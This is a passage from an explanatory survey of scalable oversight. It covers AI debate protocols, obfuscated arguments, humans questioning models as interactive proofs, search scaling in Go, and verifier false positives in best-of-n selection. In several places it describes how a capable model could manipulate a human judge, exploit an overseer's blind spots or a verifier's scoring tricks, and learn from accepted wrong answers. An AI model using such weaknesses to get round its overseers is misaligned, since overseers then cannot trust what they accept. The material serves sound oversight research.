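Leike's examples work when a certificate exists, meaning a piece of evidence that settles the question and is short enough for the judge to check. For example, a factor shows that a number isn't prime, a failing input shows that a program has a bug, and the title of the earlier painting shows that the harbour scene copies it.

Often only one of the two possible answers has a certificate. A failing input proves that a program has a bug, but there is no comparable certificate that it has none, because that claim covers every input the program could receive. A critic can therefore show the judge a fault, but the critic's silence is evidence of quality only if the critic would have found and reported a fault if there were one.

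Leike sorts tasks into levels by the help people need to judge them. People can judge level-one tasks unaided. They can judge level-two tasks with an assistant whose own work is at level one, such as a model that reports bugs they can confirm. Level-three tasks need an assistant whose work is at level two. For example, a bug might show up only in a complicated test that could itself contain mistakes, so people would need another assistant to check the test. He thinks level two alone would help a lot. For alignment research, it would cover all work without flaws that people could confirm once they were pointed out.

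He acknowledged that moving to higher levels is difficult because the assistants soon do work that people can't evaluate, and people then have to know when to trust them. A model may also be better than its trainers at recognising a task's level. It could then behave well on the tasks they can check, but not necessarily on a level-four task that appears in level-three training.

### How debate settles a long computation

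Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that he took inspiration from amplification and AlphaGo.

Suppose an account opens with a known balance and 1,000 transactions follow, each of which changes the balance by a rule that may depend on the current balance. Alice claims the closing balance is £52,310, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to check only one transaction. Bob asks Alice for the balance after transaction 500. If he accepts her figure, they agree on the balance at the start of the second half but not at the end, so the dispute moves to the second half. If he rejects her figure, the dispute moves to the first half. They then do the same with the middle of the disputed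 half.

Each round halves the disputed part, so 1,000 transactions are narrowed to one in ten rounds, and a million would be in twenty. Both sides accept the balance before that transaction and disagree about the balance after it, so the judge can work out that one step and name the winner. If Alice's closing balance is false, she has to give a false result for some step, and Bob can steer the debate to that step if he knows the true balances. If her closing balance is true, his objections lead to a step that the judge finds correct.

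Irving, Christiano and Amodei state the general result in terms of complexity classes. A judge working alone in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, can settle the problems in P. If one system can give her a certificate to check, she can settle those in NP. If two systems debate for a polynomial number of rounds and both play optimally, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

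The halving explains why memory is the limit. A machine with 300 bits of memory can be in at most 2^300 states, so it must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Halving that many steps down to one takes 300 rounds, so the judge reads 300 intermediate states and checks one step.

Optimal play is a very strong assumption. Bob has to know the account's correct balance at whatever point the debate reaches. For a computation of 2^300 steps, he would have to know the outcome of more steps than any physical computer could carry out. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. The three authors present the extension from machines to people as an analogy, and their hopes for human judges depend on a conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

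A debater might also never learn the winning strategy, even if one exists and takes little compute to follow. To argue that a system trained by debate is safe, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a good protocol, guarantees that training explores enough of the possible moves, good input from the human judges, and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

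### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after a series of debates between people. In such an argument, a debater offers a long chain of steps containing an error that neither side can find.

In the account example, Bob won because he knew every balance. Suppose instead that Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps of her own choosing, one of which is wrong, and that all of them look equally plausible to both debaters. Bob has other good reasons to believe the conclusion is false, but when he has to say which half of the argument contains the error, he can only guess. He needs ten correct guesses in a row to find it, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. If the judge instead checked one step at random, she would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and she would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance.

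For example, Alice might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually a composite number that nobody can factor. She divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number is composite without revealing a factor, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false, but neither of them knows which. Alice can make the same argument about any large number with almost no effort, while Bob, to find the false claim, would have to solve a problem that no known method can solve.

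In this case, Bob can support his objection by showing the judge the test. But if the judge can't check his reasons, as with a mathematical intuition like Ramanujan's, he can only tell her that there is a mistake somewhere in the 1,000 steps. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge believes such objections, no long argument can win, and if she ignores them, Alice can convince her of anything.

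A misleading argument takes far less effort to make than to refute, and better judges don't solve this problem. The judge in the example already makes no mistake on any step she looks at, and both debaters may be far more capable than she is.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras remove Alice's freedom to choose the steps. People first write down a procedure for answering the question. It can be long, and some steps may require human judgement, such as deciding whether a paragraph is misleading. The debaters then argue only about what the procedure would output.

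If the procedure has 1,000 steps, the honest debater runs all 1,000 and knows each result, so it can easily spot a false claim about any of them. The protocol's name refers to the efficiency of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs only polynomial computation, comparable to running the procedure itself, and still wins when the dishonest debater uses exponentially more. In the 2018 protocol, the honest debater could also need exponentially many steps. The judge has to consult people on only a few of the judgements the procedure calls for.

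Human judgements vary, so the protocol treats each one as a probability. If 70% of competent readers would call a paragraph misleading, the procedure should behave as if it had asked one of them at random. Alice might claim 71% instead of 70%. One such distortion hardly matters, but a thousand could change the outcome, and each would be too small for the judge to notice.

The proof therefore requires the procedure to be stable. A procedure has stability constant K if changing each judgement's probability by at most ε changes the final answer's probability by at most Kε. The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with K², because distinguishing two probabilities that differ by 1/K takes on the order of K² samples.

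Two invented procedures show how much K can vary. In the first, 1,000 readers say whether they approve of a report, and the final answer is "yes" with a probability equal to the share who approve. If each reader's chance of approving falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of a "yes" falls by the same amount, so K is 1. In the second, the answer is "yes" only if all 1,000 steps of an argument pass. If each step's chance of passing falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass falls to about 37%. K is then close to 1,000, and the judge might need roughly a million human judgements to catch the distortion.

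Doubly-efficient debate suits work that people know how to do but can't practically do at scale, such as comparing every clause of a contract with every other. It requires a procedure that someone can write down and the honest debater can run. It therefore doesn't cover much of what makes a strong model hard to oversee, because the model may know an answer from patterns in its training data without having such a procedure for reaching it.

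### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, again lets Alice choose how to break up the argument but gives Bob a different job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then has to say whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

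Bob can now answer Alice's 1,000 plausible steps without finding the error. He assigns each step a probability of 99.9%, which fits his belief that about one of them is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%, so her conclusion doesn't follow. To beat him, Alice has to show where his estimates are off and in which direction. She can't, because her obfuscation hides the wrong step from her too.

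The honest side needs computation comparable to its opponent's. This guarantee is weaker than the one in doubly-efficient debate, where the dishonest side could have exponentially more computation than the honest side, but it doesn't require anyone to write out the whole procedure in advance.

The result again depends on a stability condition, this time on the argument itself. Suppose Alice is honest and has a valid chain of 1,000 steps. Bob can still assign each step a probability of 99.9%, which lowers the probability of her conclusion to 37%. Alice knows that each estimate should be 100%, but a 0.1-point difference is very hard to demonstrate to a judge who works from samples. An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the estimates, and she also needs to know how to answer the smaller claims it contains. An argument based on 1,000 separate measurements,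 most of which support the same conclusion, would qualify.

Long mathematical proofs are the natural example of an unstable argument, since one false lemma on page 12 can invalidate a sixty-page proof. A proof in a formal language avoids this problem because a computer can check every line. The mathematician's proofs are in prose, so she would have to ask for a stable argument instead, and some true theorems may not have one. The theorem doesn't establish how many questions of practical interest have stable arguments, which is an empirical matter.

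### One person questioning one model

Most people who use a model have no second model arguing against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a single model before accepting or rejecting its claim. In an interactive proof, a limited verifier tests a powerful prover's claim by asking it questions. The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that makes no mistakes, while the new analysis allows for a verifier that does.

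Two numbers describe each round. The false-pass bound q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries the check out correctly. The execution bound c is the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. If every mistake she makes favours the claim, a false claim passes one round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The bound for several rounds is the product of the bounds for each round. Extra rounds also lower the guaranteed probability that a true claim gets through. If a is the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer in a round, that guaranteed probability is (ac)^n for n rounds.

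A check on matrix multiplication has a known q. Suppose the model claims that C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is at least 1/2. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while one random check takes about three million.

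The table uses q = 0.5 and assumes that the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and that an honest model always answers adequately. The last column has the same average error in the first round, but its errors are not independent. In 10% of cases, the false claim falls into a blind spot and passes every check, and in the other 90%, it passes each check with a probability of about 46%.

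| Rounds | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | False claim accepted, with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% | 29% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% | 10% |

If the person has a blind spot, the risk of accepting a false claim stops falling at 10%, and further questions only make them reject more true claims. Even 10% is optimistic when training rewards the model for accepted answers, because training will then favour false claims that fall into the blind spot.

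Zhang and colleagues rule out the blind spot by requiring both bounds to hold however the conversation has gone so far, so they don't need to assume that rounds are independent. They warn that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is no evidence for such a bound. A developer who measured 51% in a trial of single rounds could not tell from that result which column of the table applied.

Groups of judges face the same difficulty. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, claims in its textbook that a vote among enough people can reduce the number of false statements they accept to zero. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of recognising a bad argument, the majority rejects it about 98% of the time. But if the argument exploits a mistake that 60% of people make, the majority accepts it about 98% of the time, and adding voters makes acceptance more likely.

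Good values of q are also hard to achieve. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. An organiser who checks a random requirement each time may have only a 1% chance of hitting the one that fails. If she also does each check correctly only 90% of the time, she needs more than 300 passed checks to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. By then the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero. The case for adding a second debater, at least where it can find the failed requirement, is that it could name that requirement in one sentence.

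Several small checks can still be better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare five random matrix checks with a single direct multiplication that takes the same total effort. The five checks have a false-acceptance bound of 3.3%, against 6.2% for the direct method, because a person who multiplies everything out is more likely to make a mistake. The comparison uses assumed reliability figures that nobody has yet measured in people.

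In another experiment from the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without prescribed checks, so the paper's theorems don't cover the results. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. This may be because Haiku lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood. If so, it was in much the same position as the mathematician with proofs she can't follow, even though it could ask questions.

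### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving has worked on all three debate protocols. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation he cofounded to work on aligning superintelligence, according to an 80,000 Hours interview. In August 2026, he and Yudkowsky discussed their disagreements for ninety minutes at the ILIAD III conference, including a long discussion of scalable oversight. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is a written record of the conversation.

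Yudkowsky expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of systems far more intelligent than people. Irving raised his hand to show strong disagreement.

Both could accept every theorem above and still disagree, because each theorem assumes that the judge gets the last step right often enough. In the interactive-proof analysis, the manipulation that Yudkowsky warned of in 2018 lowers c. The execution bound has to hold even against a model that presents accurate answers in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake. If a very capable model could push c down from 98% to 10%, a false claim might pass even a perfect check 90% of the time.

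The best reply Irving could give is that debate can make the last step very small. A judge who only has to add one transaction to a balance is hard to manipulate. But in a dispute about a research plan or an economic policy, the last step may be deciding which of two experts to believe, which makes manipulation much easier.

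## Experiments on longer thinking, parallel samples and divided questions

Debate and interactive proofs show what a weak judge could achieve with an ideal procedure, but an overseer also needs to know how much a given amount of extra computation helps. Researchers have measured this for longer thinking, parallel attempts, and questions divided among several workers. The gains are largest on tasks where something outside the system, such as the rules of a game, determines which answer is right.

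### Search in Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games, gives the clearest measurement of longer thinking. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play the move with the highest probability, or it can first search by following many possible lines of play. Each line goes through moves to which the network gives a high probability or that the search has rarely tried, and it ends at a position the search hasn't reached before. The network estimates who will win from that position, and the program averages the estimate into its score for each move that led there. After the search, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

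*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rated the network with and without search on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone reached 3,055. With search, at five seconds a move, it reached 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

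During training, the network learned from the results of its search, much as a distilled model learns from an amplified one. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, it still played far worse without search than with it. An overseer who can search would therefore stay well ahead of an equally trained model that can't, but a developer will usually want the model to search too.

Each further gain takes more computation than the last. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives figures for KataGo, an open-source Go program. Without search, its network played like a weak professional. Simulating eight lines per move raised its rating by about 325 Elo points, and simulating 512 raised it by about 1,762, which put it more than 600 points above the best human player. Between those two settings, each doubling of the search added roughly 240 points.

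The paper is mainly about a program that learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes and beat it when KataGo was running at superhuman settings. KataGo's rating measures how well it plays against ordinary opponents, not against one that looks for its weaknesses. An overseer faces this harder kind of opponent when training rewards a model for whatever she fails to catch.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search can make up for less training. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. On a nine-by-nine board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

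At that rate, an overseer with a tenth of the model's training would need 15 times as much search to match it, and one with a thousandth would need about 3,400 times as much. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, which at the same rate would make up for a roughly 200-fold difference in training, though the real figure is probably lower because the gains flattened towards the ends of that range. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but Jones's exchange rate between training and search comes from Hex alone.

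Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training. He suggests that one can replace the other because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. He also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games, as would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won.

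### Why games are a favourable case

In that number-drawing game, everyone can see which number is highest. Similarly, the rules of Go and Hex determine the winner from the final position, without error and with almost no computation. AlphaGo Zero's search could also compute exactly which position each move would produce.

The mathematician has neither advantage with a proof in prose. When she thinks for longer, she follows more lines of argument, but she still relies on her own judgement that a step looks right. If she misunderstands a definition, she relies on the same misunderstanding more often in a longer search. Jones's exchange rate is therefore best read as optimistic for an overseer who has to rely on her own judgement.

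Longer thinking can still help on tasks without a referee, but a second look can also do harm. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) studies a controller that decides, once a model has answered, whether to accept the answer or spend more computation on it. Its most important comparison is with the simpler approach of giving the model a larger thinking budget from the start. The paper also warns that a second look can replace a correct answer with a wrong one even when overall accuracy rises. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a second look corrects 15 mistakes but makes 8 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rises to 67%, but anyone who relied on one of those 8 answers is worse off.

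### Coverage and selection

A system can also attempt the same problem many times. Two quantities then matter: coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) and the chance of picking a correct attempt.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage keeps growing over a very wide range of sample counts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repetition could also be cheaper than using a stronger model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

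Those problems came with tests that could pick out a working solution. The researchers had no such tests for MATH, a set of mathematical word problems, so they tried selecting answers by majority vote and with a reward model, which scores each answer. When the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The share answered correctly by the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 attempts, the model had produced a correct answer that this method failed to choose for more than half the problems.

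Majority voting fails here because an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will never win a vote. The reward model could use the reasoning in each solution as well as the final answer. On an easier set of problems, Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that ended in the right answer and found that the reasoning was correct in over 90% of them. A better verifier could have used that reasoning to tell good solutions from those that were right by luck.

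The models in that study are now old, but a newer analysis of the same data explains why many attempts can add less than expected. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B, from another developer, does poorly on mostly the same ones. A second model adds coverage only if it does better on the problems where the first keeps failing, and copies of one overseer will rarely do so.

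### The share of accepted outputs that are correct

Even if some attempts are correct, a verifier also lets some wrong ones through. Let p be the model's accuracy, t the share of good outputs that the verifier accepts, and f its false positive rate. Out of all outputs, a fraction pt are good and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are bad and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

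pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, then out of 1,000 outputs the verifier accepts 180 correct ones and 80 incorrect ones, so 69% of what it accepts is correct. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 correct outputs and 98 incorrect ones, and the share falls to 16%. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the model produces 49 incorrect outputs for every correct one in the second case, compared with four in the first.

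Drawing again until the verifier accepts something doesn't raise this share, because each new output comes from the same mixture and meets the same verifier. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws N outputs and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given output, the system submits a correct answer with probability

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

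The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts any answer. At 2% accuracy, the chance of submitting a correct answer is 11% after ten draws and just under 16% after a hundred. Further draws add almost nothing, although coverage rises from 87% after a hundred draws to nearly 100% after a thousand.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where the odds that an accepted output is correct equal the odds before checking multiplied by t/f. The verifier above multiplies the odds by nine. If only 2% of outputs are correct, an overseer who accepts 90% of the correct ones would need a false positive rate of about 0.2% for 90% of the accepted outputs to be correct. The mathematician who accepted half of the strong model's correct proofs and half of its wrong ones had a t/f of 1, so checking did not change the odds.

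Amplification can improve t/f, or it can supply more attempts. Only the first raises the ceiling.

### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 per task on another. They accepted the programs that passed the standard tests, then ran a larger set of hidden tests to see which of these worked. For example, one task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's function first converted every number to a whole number. It passed the standard tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

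A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were false positives of this kind. As a result, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The false positives also tended to be worse code in other ways, such as ignoring the naming style the prompt asked for.

A false positive can be worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses c points. Submitting an accepted answer then gains points on average only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). If c is 4, the threshold is 80%, so answers accepted by the verifier that is right 69% of the time should not be submitted. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they report, even when computation was treated as free.

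The best number is small because a model solves easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where p is low and the formula gives a worse share. With more attempts, the false positive rate climbed steeply for one of the Llama models and slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

Repeated use can also make a good verifier look unreliable. If a verifier passes 1% of bad outputs and a model submits a hundred bad ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) develops a stopping rule that keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a level the user chooses.

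If accepted solutions are used for training, the model can learn from the verifier's mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that taking many samples raises the chance that a very hard problem contributes at least one accepted solution to the training data, correct or not. Suppose a model can't solve a problem at all and the verifier passes 2% of its wrong solutions. The chance that a wrong solution enters the data is about 15% with 8 attempts and over 99% with 256.

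### Verifiers since 2025

Better verifiers are the natural remedy, and some recent results are good. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a learned selector on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On problems where 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, majority voting chose wrongly in 24.7% of cases and the learned selector in 3.1%. But Countdown solutions are easy to verify, since anyone can check them by doing the arithmetic.

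Long proofs are closer to the mathematician's problem. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. Human experts, most with advanced training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% correct. The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps.

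The weaker verifiers accepted nearly everything. The published averages for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. By the formula, 60% of the steps it accepted were correct, barely more than the 58% before checking. GPT-5 did much better. Its averages imply accuracies of about 94% and 79% on the two kinds of step, though it is unclear which figure belongs to which kind. Depending on which is which, between 86% and 95% of the steps it accepted were correct. GPT-5 had also written some of the solutions it was marking, and stronger models have appeared since, so its score is a poor guide to current verifiers.

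Pandit and colleagues also found that verifiers improved with longer thinking but gained little from pooling several parallel judgements. That fits the formula if longer thinking uncovers errors that a quick reading misses, while parallel readings all miss the same ones. Longer thinking also takes more compute, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that verifiers that only produce a score are more practical within realistic compute budgets than verifiers that write out their reasoning.

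A verifier may also succeed by solving the problem itself, which is less useful to an overseer who can't. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving for questions about videos. It compares how often a verifier is right when it chooses among candidate answers with how often it is right when it answers the same questions without seeing the candidates. Across five verifiers, the benefit of seeing the candidates shrank as the verifier's own accuracy rose. The weakest verifier benefited most, which is encouraging for oversight. However, verifiers below a certain level of ability tended to favour answers near the start of the list over those the video supported.

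AI systems that write mathematics have made good verification more urgent. When such a system stores each lemma it accepts and builds on it, false lemmas can pile up until they ruin the run. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares this to a denial-of-service attack, and concludes that the verifier's computation should increase along with the generator's. Its proposed verifier rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small, fixed share of correct ones. In the formula, this lowers f without lowering t much.

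The best way to divide a budget between attempts and checks depends on the task. Iyengar's planning method measures a model and a verifier on a small pilot set, then chooses how many attempts and checks to run. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short on some task. But the method needs correct labels for the pilot set, and an overseer can't label proofs that nobody can judge. A pilot set of easier proofs may give a misleadingly low false positive rate.

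### Voting and shared errors

Pooling several judgements can work very well if their errors are independent. In the earlier example of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 voters are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the 51 correct votes needed for a majority are about two standard deviations below the average. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

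Real voters find some questions harder than others. Suppose that each voter has a 70% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Each voter's average accuracy is still 60%, but the majority now gets nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the harder ones wrong, so its accuracy is about 75%. If all 101 voters always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

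AI judges do share errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. When judges share errors, adding more of them can make accepted answers less reliable. This happens when a majority vote raises f by a larger factor than t. For instance, suppose half the answers are correct, and one judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If a panel accepts 95% and 35%, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 75% to 73%. In Iyengar's tests of real judges, f rose by a larger factor than t on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of graduate science questions.

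An overseer could instead require an output to pass every check. If the checks are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the output is right by t/f. For a model that is right 2% of the time and a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the chance that an output is right rises to 16% after it passes one check, 62% after two and 94% after three. Adding checks is a much better use of computation than drawing more outputs.

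*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses checks that share blind spots. Suppose 2% of bad outputs pass every check and the others pass each check about 8% of the time, so the average false positive rate is still 10%. The share of correct outputs then peaks at 42% after three checks. Further checks lower it, because they keep rejecting some good outputs while the bad ones in the blind spot always pass. As with the rounds of questioning described earlier, testing single checks would not reveal the blind spot.

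### Over-optimisation in best-of-n

Many systems sample n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Another problem with this method is that a very high score can reflect either a very good output or a very large error by the verifier, and the search finds more of both as n grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of true human preference. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used the smaller models to select outputs. As selection became stronger, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and could then fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduced this decline.

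They described the strength of selection by how far best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs away from the model's usual one. The distance is d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n), and for best-of-n the true score followed a curve of the form

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The true score then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 draws, where it is 1.0. It is 0.83 at ten draws and 0.81 at ten thousand, so the extra 9,990 draws leave the user slightly worse off than at ten.

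Iyengar's later analysis explains why this can happen. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores, so the verifier's average reliability no longer matters.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. A model is right 20% of the time. The verifier gives a high score to 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. The rest get a low score, except for one wrong output in a thousand, which uses a trick to get a perfect score. No correct output gets a perfect score.

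| Draws | At least one is correct | Random choice among high or perfect scores is correct | Highest-scoring output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 65% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 64% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 69% | 31% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 69% | 0.02% |

A verifier could also be most reliable where its scores are highest, in which case choosing the top-scoring candidate would beat choosing at random. Iyengar treats this as an empirical question, but it is hard to answer in advance, because a trick that appears in 8 out of 10,000 outputs will probably not show up in a trial of a hundred. An amplified overseer with better average judgement may still fall for such a trick, and a model is more likely to find it the more candidates it tries on her.

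### Divided questions

Splitting a question could help in a different way, by replacing a judgement the overseer can't make with several that she can. The 2018 amplification experiments tested this on five small computational tasks, including the repeated shuffle described earlier. In the other four, the model had to work out the value of a variable after a series of assignments, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of a tree.

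Each task has a natural way to split its questions. In the adding task, for example, the pattern 0\*\*1\*\* stands for every six-digit string of zeros and ones with 0 in the first place and 1 in the fourth. Filling the first free place with 0 and then with 1 gives two smaller sums, which add up to the original one. At the start of training, the model answered at random. It first learned the questions that need no splitting, then questions whose parts it could already answer, and gradually worked up to harder ones.

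The model solved all five tasks, although the only standard for its answers was the rule for splitting questions and combining answers. Christiano and colleagues had to make sure the training questions included the subquestions the rule would produce. For a real task, someone would have to anticipate those subquestions or build a process that collects them.

They concede that solving parts separately can be much less efficient than solving the problem as a whole. Applying their own rules directly would have been inefficient on every task. The trained model could avoid this by finding its own method, but an overseer who checks its work by dividing it into parts would still have to do all the extra work.

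In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried division on a task people care about, summarising books. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries of passages short enough to read quickly, so they could supervise the work without reading the book.

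The model produced sensible summaries of whole books, and about 5% of them matched the quality of summaries written by people. Many contained the important events but lacked coherence. Dividing the book makes this kind of fault likely, even if each summary is good given what its author saw. If a remark in chapter 2 becomes important only in chapter 30, the person judging the summary of chapter 2 has no reason to want it kept, and later steps can't recover it once it is gone.

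Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, tested the idea with people as the workers. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was sound, without seeing the review or the other steps. The group could expose some of the bad arguments, because arguing for a false claim often required an implausible step.

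But the participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. If each person recognises a sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument of five steps passes only 59% of the time. Asking several people about each step would help with careless mistakes, but it would help less if the step is ambiguous without the rest of the argument, since everyone judging it lacks the same context.

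Ought's result is the most direct evidence here on whether people can do what the short program did in the 2018 experiments, but it is weak support at best. The arguments were far shorter than a sixty-page proof. However, the participants used an early design, and Ought expected better instructions and more varied evidence to improve the results.

Another approach divides the work by field of expertise. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer, such as a diagnosis that could fall within any of several medical fields. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't heart disease. For each question, the method selects one possible answer at random, and a specialist in that answer's field judges whether it is correct. The specialist usually rules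 it out.

These rejections are enough to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose there are four possible answers, and the model's answer differs from the one the specialist ruled out 90% of the time. When the model is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random. The two coincide a third of the time. Since they coincided on 10% of the questions, the model must be wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%. In general, with K possible answers and a share q of questions on which the model avoids the rejected one, its estimated accuracy is

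(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer. With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, nearly four rejections are needed to give as precise an estimate as one correct answer. The researchers tested the approach on medical and financial questions. They also used the estimate to choose between AI agent designs, and the agents improved.

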